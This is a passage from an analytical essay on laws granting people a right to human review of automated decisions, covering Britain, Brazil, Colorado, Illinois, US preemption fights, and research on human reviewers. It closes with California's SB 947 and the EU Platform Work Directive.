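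Article 22A of the rewrite could help her. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a bank cannot escape the rules by having staff rubber-stamp refusals. The EU's Article 22 has no such definition. But Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, and a loose definition would undo much of the benefit.

Opponents, including the Open Rights Group and several members of the House of Lords, warned that the act might also endanger Britain's adequacy decision from the EU. The Commission renewed the decision for six years in December 2025, so Britain did not have to keep the stricter rule to retain its access to European data.

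### Brazil removes the human reviewer

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to request human review of decisions that were made solely by automated systems and affected their interests. That December, President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure kept the right to a review but deleted the requirement that a person carry it out.

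Congress tried to restore the requirement in a milder form that would have let the data protection authority consider a company's size and how much data it processed. In July 2019 the new president, Jair Bolsonaro, vetoed that paragraph. He argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would reduce lending by interfering with credit scoring. He also mentioned inflation and monetary policy in his veto message. Digital rights and consumer groups campaigned against the veto. The lower house voted to override it, but the Senate fell narrowly short of the required majority.

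The argument that human review would cost too much was weak, because Brazil's Congress had already allowed for lighter duties on small companies. People also rarely contest decisions, even when an insurer has refused to pay for their care. A free review of a loan refusal might have attracted more requests, though, and banks would have had to hire people to handle them. The law did not come into force until September 2020, so Brazilians lost the right to a human reviewer before anyone had used it or could measure its cost.

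### Colorado postpones its law, then replaces it

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the first broad American state law on automated decisions. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess each system's impact. People who received an adverse decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

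Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act reluctantly because he worried that it would deter innovation, and he asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and business groups lobbied for changes, mostly because of the cost of compliance, while consumer groups and unions defended the original. Lawmakers tried to agree on a replacement in an August 2025 special session. Talks failed over how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that use their systems, so the legislature moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

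The delay gave opponents another legislative session and time to go to court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments. It keeps the rights to notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, correction of data, and human review, though a business must offer that review only as far as commercially reasonable.

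Postponing a law can make it harder to defend, even though the delay looks like the mildest cut and leaves the text unchanged. Colorado postponed its act, so no resident ever used the original version, and its defenders had no successful cases to point to when lawmakers reopened it. The risk is similar wherever lawmakers postpone duties that companies dislike, as the EU did in 2026 with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

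### Illinois counts people instead of scans

After *Cothron v. White Castle* made every scan a separate violation, business groups argued that the resulting damages could bankrupt employers who had harmed nobody. In August 2024 Illinois amended its biometric privacy act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover only once. The amendment also lets companies obtain consent by electronic signature.

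Limiting each worker to one recovery would have cut White Castle's possible damages from more than $17 billion to $9.5 million if the company was negligent, or $47.5 million if it was reckless.

Some business groups and Republican lawmakers wanted a deeper cut that would clearly cover lawsuits already filed. The legislature did not say whether its limit applied to those lawsuits, and federal trial judges disagreed. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that it did, because the amendment changed only the remedy. Lawmakers can therefore shrink a claim after it is filed by limiting the remedy, but it would be much harder to do so by changing the duty that the company had broken.

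Privacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois had resisted earlier bills that would have exempted employers or ended private lawsuits. They preserved the most important protection, the right of individuals, including employees, to sue. At $1,000 per person, a class action over thousands of workers is still worth a lawyer's time, and a company still has good reason to ask for consent.

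### Washington against the states

Federal law can displace state law in the United States, as the patients suing UnitedHealth found. Lawyers call this preemption.

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to block most state AI laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI or "automated decision systems" for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, with support from large technology companies and investors. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with fifty different sets of rules, and that the burden would help China. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did many Republican governors and child safety groups. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence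 bill failed later that year.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states that had "onerous" ones with the loss of some broadband funding. It singled out Colorado's act, on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do so. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state laws it considered too burdensome. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed one, and state laws remained enforceable unless a court blocked them.

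The argument about fifty sets of rules has some force, since a lender operating nationwide would have to write different notices for Colorado and California, but it supports having one national rule rather than none. The GDPR also replaced differing national laws, and it gave Europeans a stronger right against automated decisions than they had before. The 2025 moratorium would have removed rights under state law without creating any federal right, so a refused applicant in Colorado would have been left with the older credit and discrimination laws.

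### What the surviving rights have in common

Most of the rights that survived apply only after a decision, and only if the person affected acts. People in Britain, Brazil and Colorado can all ask for a review, and people in Illinois can still sue. Lawmakers mostly removed duties that companies owed before anyone complained, such as the need for an exception in Britain and the impact assessments in Colorado. This is because a duty that applies to every decision costs a company money each time, while a right to contest costs little if few people use it. A right to request a review can also be cut back if the review requires staff. Brazil dropped the requirement that a person conduct the review, and Colorado limited human review to what is commercially reasonable.

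The rights that survived had usually also taken effect before lawmakers reconsidered them. Illinois's biometric privacy act had been in force for 16 years, and it had led to large settlements and given lawyers a strong interest in defending it. Brazil's requirement of a human reviewer and Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination had no such defenders because neither had taken effect.

Britain cut back its Article 22 even though it had applied since 2018. A British government with a majority can rewrite a statute fairly quickly. In the EU, the Commission must propose a change, and both the European Parliament and most member states must agree to it. A court could also strike down an amendment that went too far, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. These obstacles may be why the EU's Article 22 still restricts a decision before anyone objects, while the British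 version mostly depends on someone complaining.

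## Whether a human decision-maker protects people

Most of the rights that survived revision let people ask for a person's attention after software has decided. A refused applicant gains from this only if the person corrects mistakes, treats her better than the software did, or answers for the decision in a way that software cannot. Supporters of a right to a human decision make four main arguments:

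- Accuracy: Software makes mistakes when its data are wrong or incomplete. A person who listens to the applicant can correct them. Therefore applicants should be able to have a person decide.
- Dignity: Institutions should treat people as individuals who can speak for themselves. Software sorts people by traits they share with others, and it cannot listen. Therefore a person should decide.
- Accountability: Whoever decides should give reasons and take the blame for mistakes. Software can do neither. Therefore a person should decide.
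- Role reversal: In a democracy, anyone who judges others should be open to the same kind of judgment. A machine cannot stand trial. Therefore a machine should not be a judge.

### Does review reduce mistakes?

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq says he thinks this story is misleading. Every system makes some mistakes, he argues, so lawmakers should compare the total number of mistakes with and without human reviewers. Software often predicts better than people do where there is plenty of past data, so a reviewer may add more mistakes than she removes. Huq calls this "undue process".

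One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents pressed for the change. The people who took over had a far lower hit rate. Another is federal sentencing. After the US Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew, and one study found that a defendant might get six months more from a harsh judge. Flint is the better example, because a pipe is either defective or not. The differences between judges show that some sentences were wrong, but the guidelines may have been wrong too.

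Human review reduces errors only when the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 40% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. She removes 40 errors and adds 18, so 78 remain instead of 100. If she wrongly overturns 5% of the correct decisions, she adds 45 errors and the total rises to 105. Even a low rate of wrongful overturning adds many errors because there are nine correct decisions for every wrong one.

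Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). The table applies this condition to different kinds of software.

| Software's error rate | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions she wrongly overturns | Errors in 1,000 before review | Errors after review |
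|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 100 | 78 |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 100 | 105 |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 20 | 32 |
| 93% | 40% | 5% | 930 | 562 |

Better software makes the reviewer's job harder. When the software gets only 2% of decisions wrong, a reviewer does more harm than good if she overturns more than about one in 120 of the correct ones. At the other extreme, Michigan reviewed its automated fraud accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Almost any reviewer would have helped there, but more than half of the accusations would still have been wrong, so the state needed to stop using the software to accuse people.

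These figures assume that somebody reviews every decision, but under a right to contest, the people affected choose whether to ask for a review. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are loan refusals, 100 of them wrong. Half of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, and so do 10% of the others. The reviewer receives 140 files, 50 of which contain a mistake. If she wrongly overturns 5% of the correct refusals she reviews, she corrects 20 errors and adds about five, leaving about 85 wrong decisions.

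Huq doubts that wrongly refused people are so much more likely to appeal. He expects wealth and social class to predict who appeals, and some people with no good case to appeal and win. If 14% of both the wrongly and the rightly refused loan applicants appealed, the same reviewer would correct about six errors and add about six. The benefit of appeals therefore depends on whether wrongly refused people are more likely to make them. Patients who appealed against denials by private Medicare insurers won more than 80% of the time. This suggests either that wrongly refused patients were more likely to appeal or that the insurers made a great many mistakes, and review would have helped in both cases. But even in the favourable loan example, about 80 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants still do not get their loans.

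Opting out is simpler to assess because a human decision-maker replaces the software. If loan officers get 15% of applications wrong and the software gets 10% wrong, opting out would add an expected 50 mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

Counting every mistake equally can also mislead. If a reviewer of benefit refusals corrects 40 wrongful refusals but adds 45 wrongful payments, review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does over an eighth more harm than a wrongful payment, and it usually does much more. In bail decisions, though, wrongly releasing somebody may lead to a serious violent crime. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. High stakes make it more important to reduce mistakes, but that doesn't mean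 a human reviewer will reduce them.

Huq also objects that new information often cannot change the outcome of a review. If a law lists the facts that count, an applicant gains nothing by raising others. That is true of some benefit rules, but it does not apply to Taylor's complaint, because the background check got her record wrong.

### How reviewers respond to a machine's advice

Researchers have tested assumptions about human reviewers for decades. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed officials' discretion, and seven called for meaningful human involvement. Green then reviewed the research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight.

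Some reviewers trust the machine too much, and others override it badly. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the software recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the software's advice did not solve the problem, and in some experiments they made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

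Green's review also includes some more encouraging findings. Staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. In experiments, people did better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

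Most experiments use students or online volunteers, but a few have tested officials. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. In an earlier experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit investigations had made them more careful. In *Just Like I Thought* (2023), Friso Selten and colleagues tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers followed its recommendations when they agreed with their own judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no difference.

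The European Commission's research centre ran a larger test with professionals in the summer of 2023. Its full report, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, came out in January 2025. In the test, 528 people in Italy and Germany did sums against the clock and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well a person would do. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each picked one person from each of 12 pairs of these participants, and earned more if the person they picked had done well.

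Some professionals decided alone, while others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. They followed both kinds equally often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

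The advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair AI showed no gender bias but still favoured Germans. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends clear rules on overriding and continuous monitoring of the results.

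Kyra Wilson and colleagues got a different result in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen CVs with simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of all races at equal rates. With biased advice, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Wilson's participants mostly followed the advice, unlike the Commission's professionals, who mostly followed their own judgment, but neither group reliably rejected biased recommendations.

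The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look at the list or skip it, and they could also search the database themselves. The researchers compared the rates at which women and men reached the shortlist. A ratio of 1 meant equal treatment, and a lower ratio meant women were underrepresented.

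If Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list had a ratio of 0.81, and those who looked at the list and then searched for themselves had 0.85. In this second group, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates picked from the list and 0.88 for those found afterwards. So the recruiters corrected part of the software's bias, more through their own searches than through their choices from the list.

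Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so this was not a randomised experiment. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the ratio does not show whether the recruiters found better candidates. Still, the conditions were unusually good for oversight. The recruiters could not see names, photos or genders, and they looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy, which is much more review than a loan officer does when only approving or rejecting a score.

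The Jobindex software matched the text of CVs to job adverts, and nobody retrained it during the study. Language models have improved greatly since then. If stronger models make fewer mistakes, checking every decision should become harder to justify on grounds of accuracy. Reviewing contested decisions should be easier to justify, because an applicant can supply facts the software never had. None of these experiments tested this kind of review, since they studied people who saw a machine's advice while deciding, not people who heard a complaint afterwards.

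### Dignity and the experience of a hearing

Some people would want a person to decide even if the person made more mistakes. Huq argues that "dignity" is too vague to support a right to a human decision, and cites a survey that found five different meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also questions whether people always treat each other with more dignity than machines do. An overworked welfare official may humiliate or dislike a claimant, whereas a machine does not judge her character. He adds that the wish for a human decision-maker might fade as people grow up with automated decisions.

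Research on whether people consider human or AI judges fairer has given mixed results. Some of it suggests that people see human judges as fairer. Lat calls this difference the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found the gap in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. Participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because of concerns about dignity.

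Workplace studies disagree about whether people consider AI decisions fairer than human ones. Kaya and Bogers summarise one in which employees considered AI performance reviews fairer and more accurate than those of the average manager. In another, people recruited online also rated AI decisions on job applications as fairer. A third found that applicants considered AI screening of CVs less fair than screening by people. Part of the disagreement may come from whom the AI is compared with, since an average manager sets a lower standard than a careful judge.

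These findings support a right to a hearing more than a right to a human decision-maker. They also measure how people feel about a procedure, and a claimant can leave a polite interview satisfied even if the official had no power to change the result. There is some evidence that people who get a hearing are more willing to obey the law afterwards, but Huq notes that other researchers have challenged this evidence.

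Dignity may also mean that an institution should judge a person by her own conduct and not by statistics about people like her. Huq replies that human decisions rely on generalisations too, and that software can take individual facts into account. He accepts a narrower version of the argument for decisions about the past. If an agency accuses people of fraud because similar people often commit it, being honest does not protect them from accusation, so the accusations cannot deter fraud. He regards this as the state's concern and not the individual's. That seems too hasty, since the honest claimant who is falsely accused has the most to lose.

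*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a more practical basis for contesting decisions. It also treats dignity as too malleable to be a sufficient basis on its own, and it would let people challenge a decision on the ground that a general rule does not fit their case. This gives a reviewer a specific question to answer, and repeated challenges can show the organisation where its rule fails. Huq worries that correcting cases one at a time delays repairs to the whole system, but complaints are often how the people who run a system learn that it needs repair.

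### Who takes the blame

The argument from accountability assumes that a person who signs a decision will answer for it. According to Green, human oversight often shifts blame away from the people who chose the software. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Clyde (2021) makes a similar point in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* about social media moderators, who are responsible for decisions but have little power over the system that sends them posts. He adds that a company with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need the software.

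Clyde's last point applies to reviewing every decision but not to reviewing only complaints. A bank that automates 1,000 refusals and has an employee reconsider the 140 that drew complaints still saves most of the work. Whether the employee has any real power is a separate question, which courts have tried to settle with the test for meaningful involvement.

Huq also points out that officials often give no reasons for their decisions, for example when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He argues that designers build their reasons into software beforehand, when they choose its purpose and data. This would not satisfy someone who wants to know why her own application failed, but she could get an explanation even if software made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has required companies to explain automated decisions, and American lenders must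 give reasons whether or not they use software.

Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. This would put responsibility on the people who can change the system. The proposal would also need somebody with the power to refuse approval, because officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme ignored legal advice they already had.

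### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment without claiming that it is more accurate. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be vulnerable to being judged, so the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the jury trial, where a juror who could one day be a defendant has a reason to take the defendant's position seriously. They do not claim that juries came into existence for this reason.

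This argument already allows that machines may make fewer mistakes, so evidence that they do does not refute it. Someone who accepts the argument must say how many extra wrongful convictions are worth tolerating to keep human judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, challenges the argument on other grounds. He accepts that human judges should be open to judgment, but sees this as a means to other ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in another way.

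Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have since argued that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. Huq had already raised the difficulty that mercy is discretionary and nobody has a right to it. A defendant could still have a right to a judge capable of mercy, even if she has no right to receive it.

Role reversal is a better argument for excluding machines from criminal verdicts than for any general right to a human decision-maker. A juror judges a fellow citizen on behalf of the public. A loan officer may apply for a loan herself one day, but she works for a bank, which does not claim to be democratic. The argument is also weaker for professional judges than for jurors, since few judges ever become defendants. It would not help most people whom software turns down for credit, jobs or insurance.

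### The case in human rights law

In a 2023 post for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany considers whether the right to a human decision should count as a human right. He writes that everybody has human rights, nobody can lose them, and states must protect them, even against private companies. He adds that supporters of a new human right usually give moral reasons, show that a problem is serious enough to justify the costs, and point to broad political support.

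Shany finds the moral reasons for the right in the laws and their explanatory documents. Lawmakers have cited arbitrary decisions, discrimination, a lack of accountability, and the indignity of being judged through a "data shadow" by something without empathy. They have also cited how fast AI is spreading. They have rarely claimed broad political support, but Shany expects this to change because countries in several regions have adopted versions of the right. He thinks a resolution of the UN General Assembly or Human Rights Council could speed up recognition and settle what the right contains.

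Shany's *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* presents this method as quality control for new human rights. The method partly answers Philip Alston's worry that institutions proclaim new rights too easily. But it examines the reasons lawmakers give, and some of those reasons depend on facts. If human reviewers do not prevent discrimination, as the Commission's experiment suggests, then preventing discrimination is a poor reason for the right, even if many preambles cite it.

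Shany's prediction about the law's direction is more convincing than the justification. Portugal, Spain and Italy have put versions of the right in digital charters, and the EU's 2022 declaration on digital rights promises human supervision of algorithms that affect fundamental rights. None of these documents is binding. Shany also accepts that laws still differ on whether the right is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. The evidence on human reviewers has different implications for each.

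### Better machines, better decisions, or more control

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The software could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common industry performance standards. Auditors could inspect its code and test how it behaves in use. He leaves to later work what due process, privacy and equality would require of the software. The right would cover only tasks suited to machines. He thinks this excludes decisions that involve ethical judgment or for which there is too little data, so humans would still decide many court cases.

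Huq's proposal has the advantage that reducing an error rate from 10% to 5% helps 50 people in every 1,000, including those who never complain. But "well-calibrated" would need a precise definition. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default. A score can meet that standard and still make more mistakes about one racial group than another, and Huq notes that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once. Somebody would also have to enforce the standard, which can be hard. Few employers, for example, have published an audit under New York City's rule for hiring tools. A refused applicant can ask for a review herself, but she cannot check a system's calibration.

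Coglianese largely agrees with Huq. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that people should get whichever decision is better, a human's or a machine's. He reports that customers who used eBay's fully automated system for resolving disputes were more likely to return than customers who had never had a dispute. He also suggests that people who now wait years for an official's decision might prefer a machine's, and might one day demand a right to it. The eBay example is weaker evidence than it seems, because frequent customers have more disputes and are also more likely to return. His principle is hard to reject when everybody agrees on what makes a decision better, but when people disagree, as they do about how to weigh a wrongful detention against a wrongful release, somebody has to choose the measure first.

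In 2026 the law professor Jeremias Adam-Prassl went further in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concluding that Article 22 has failed on every ground given for it, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to protect human agency instead, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". Broadly, people could shape a system before anyone uses it, challenge its results afterwards, and supervise the whole. His plan would still let people contest decisions in some form, but it would no longer rely on one employee to check each decision.

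The evidence on reviewers supports much of this verdict, but Article 22 has done more than lead companies to add human reviewers. Three Uber drivers won in Amsterdam because the company could not prove that its staff had really made the decisions, and in August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions that it found breached the article. In both cases the article required Uber to be able to justify its decisions, and nobody had to show that a human would have judged the drivers more accurately.

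## The routes open to a right to a human decision-maker

Since 2024, lawmakers have passed laws on dismissals, medical insurance, court judgments and customer service that each require a person to be involved at some point, although researchers have not settled how much human reviewers help. None of these laws is as broad as Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU may soon loosen. Supporters of a stronger right to a human decision have five routes, each of which gives people something different.

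| Route | Leading instruments | What a person gets | Who enforces it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | California's SB 947; the EU's Platform Work Directive | A human check on dismissal or account closure | Labour officials and prosecutors in California; data protection authorities in the EU | Each law covers only some workers |
| Single sectors | US state laws on health insurers; Italy's AI law of 2025 | A decision by a doctor or a judge | Insurance regulators; appeal courts | Federal law shields many American health plans |
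| Customer service | California's AB 1609; EU rules on distance selling; Spain's customer service law | Somebody to talk to | Prosecutors and consumer authorities | That person may have no power to change anything |
| General AI and privacy law | The EU's AI Act; California's privacy rules | An explanation, an opt-out or an appeal | Market surveillance authorities; California's privacy regulator and attorney general | Delays and exceptions |
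| Constitutions and treaties | The Council of Europe's AI convention | Safeguards that each state designs for itself | The states that ratify it | No court can hear a complaint under the treaty |

### Dismissal by software in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note that no other US state bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

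Suppose software at a Fresno warehouse scores employees on speed and recommends dismissing a woman who has fallen behind. From 1 July 2027, under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), her employer may not dismiss her on that recommendation alone. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a person must first corroborate it, using the data behind the score or other relevant information, such as her personnel file, her manager's evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If that person cannot corroborate the score, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against her.

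When the employer dismisses her, it must also tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, whom she can contact, and that she can ask for a description of the data the software used about her. The employer may not retaliate against her for asking.

This is a limited form of exclusion, because the employer must involve a person whether or not the employee objects. The act does not let her contest the dismissal, since the contact named in the notice only has to give her information.

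SB 947 can require little of the reviewer. In June 2026 the bill still required "an independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), but the final text accepts corroboration from the same data the software used. If the warehouse scanner recorded the woman's medical breaks as idle time, a reviewer who only checks the scanner's log will find the score correct. The bill also does not require the reviewer to have any particular training or enough time for the review.

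California's law also does not define "primarily". An employer might argue that the score was only one factor among several, an argument that employers in New York can use to avoid the city's hiring law. California has made this argument harder to win, because once a labour official or prosecutor has shown that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. Three Uber drivers won their case in Amsterdam because Uber could not prove something very similar.

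The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $50, an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews when it expected officials to catch fewer than one violation in ten. They might well catch fewer. Nearly 17 million Californians work for wages or salaries. The state's Labor Commissioner warned that, under an earlier version of the bill, the office would need extra money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025).

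Officials and prosecutors can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal fees. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (the law firm CDF Labor Law, 2026) mentions reinstatement as a possible remedy. One large case could therefore cost an employer far more than $500 per dismissal. But an employee has to persuade an official to bring the case, because the act gives her no private right of action.

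### What the bill's supporters gave up

The earlier version, SB 7, reached Newsom in September 2025, and he vetoed it in October. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both bills, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored them. They got SB 947 signed after narrowing it considerably.

| | SB 7, as vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, as introduced in February 2026 | SB 947, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the employer uses the software | Yes, 30 days | No | No |
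| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Workers' power to sue | No | Yes | No |
| Software that predicts workers' behaviour | Banned only for targeting workers who exercise their rights | Banned more broadly | Banned only for targeting workers who exercise their rights |
| Access to the worker's own data | A copy of the last 12 months | A copy | A description |

Supporters gave up advance notice because Governor Newsom had objected to it. He complained that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most harmless tools. He also objected to its limit on using customer ratings as the main input, and SB 947 left that limit out. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) reports that he pointed to California's new privacy rules on automated decisions as an alternative.

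The Assembly removed workers' power to sue from SB 7 before the bill reached Newsom, along with their rights to appeal a decision and to correct their data. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) shows that McNerney restored the power to sue in February 2026. By June it had been removed again. Even so, business groups warned that any misstep would lead to costly litigation for even the smallest employers.

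The bill covered contractors until at least June, when Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents. The final text covers only employees. Newsom's published objections did not concern contractors or lawsuits, so the supporters gave up more than he had publicly asked for. They may have needed to do so to get the votes or his signature.

Leaving out contractors was probably the biggest loss. Much of the best evidence of dismissal by software comes from app-based drivers, who generally count as contractors in California under a 2020 ballot measure. SB 947 would give an employee in the company's office a reviewer and a notice, but it would give nothing to a Los Angeles driver when software closes their account.

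The new bill also gave supporters some things that SB 7 had not. SB 7 already required a reviewer, but the new bill barred employers from acting on a score that the reviewer found wrong. It also changed the penalty from a flat $500 to $500 per violation and put the burden of proof on the employer. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed this bill too, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

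### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Glovo, a group California left out. Its main rules on automated decisions protect the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Under Article 10, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must ensure that the staff who supervise their systems have the competence, training and authority to do so, and must protect them from dismissal or discipline for overruling the software. California has no equivalent of this protection, which matters because an employee who often disagrees with a system her managers paid for may worry about her job.

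Article 11 also requires the platform to give written reasons for closing an account by the day the closure takes effect. The worker can contest the decision by asking for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

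An Uber driver in Amsterdam would be in a much better position than one in Los Angeles. She would not have to prove that a decision was "solely" automated, as she would under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human decision-maker for every account closure. Uber could still have an employee approve closures without examining them, but the directive's rules on training and authority would make that easier to challenge. If her government has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law, though, she generally cannot enforce it against a private platform.

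The larger gap affects most European workers, who do not work through a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces, but Parliament cannot start legislation itself.

Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October, requires employers to tell each employee in writing that they use automated systems (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*). If the systems contribute to decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, employers must also explain the criteria and operating rules. New employees get this information before they start. Existing employees can ask for it, and the employer has 30 working days to reply.

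Spanish employees thus have a form of the advance notice that Newsom vetoed. The decree does not give them a right to have a person review a dismissal, so for that they depend on Article 22 and ordinary employment law. Advance notice helps them use those laws, because an employee who knows that software measures her breaks can ask about it if she is dismissed.

### Denials of care

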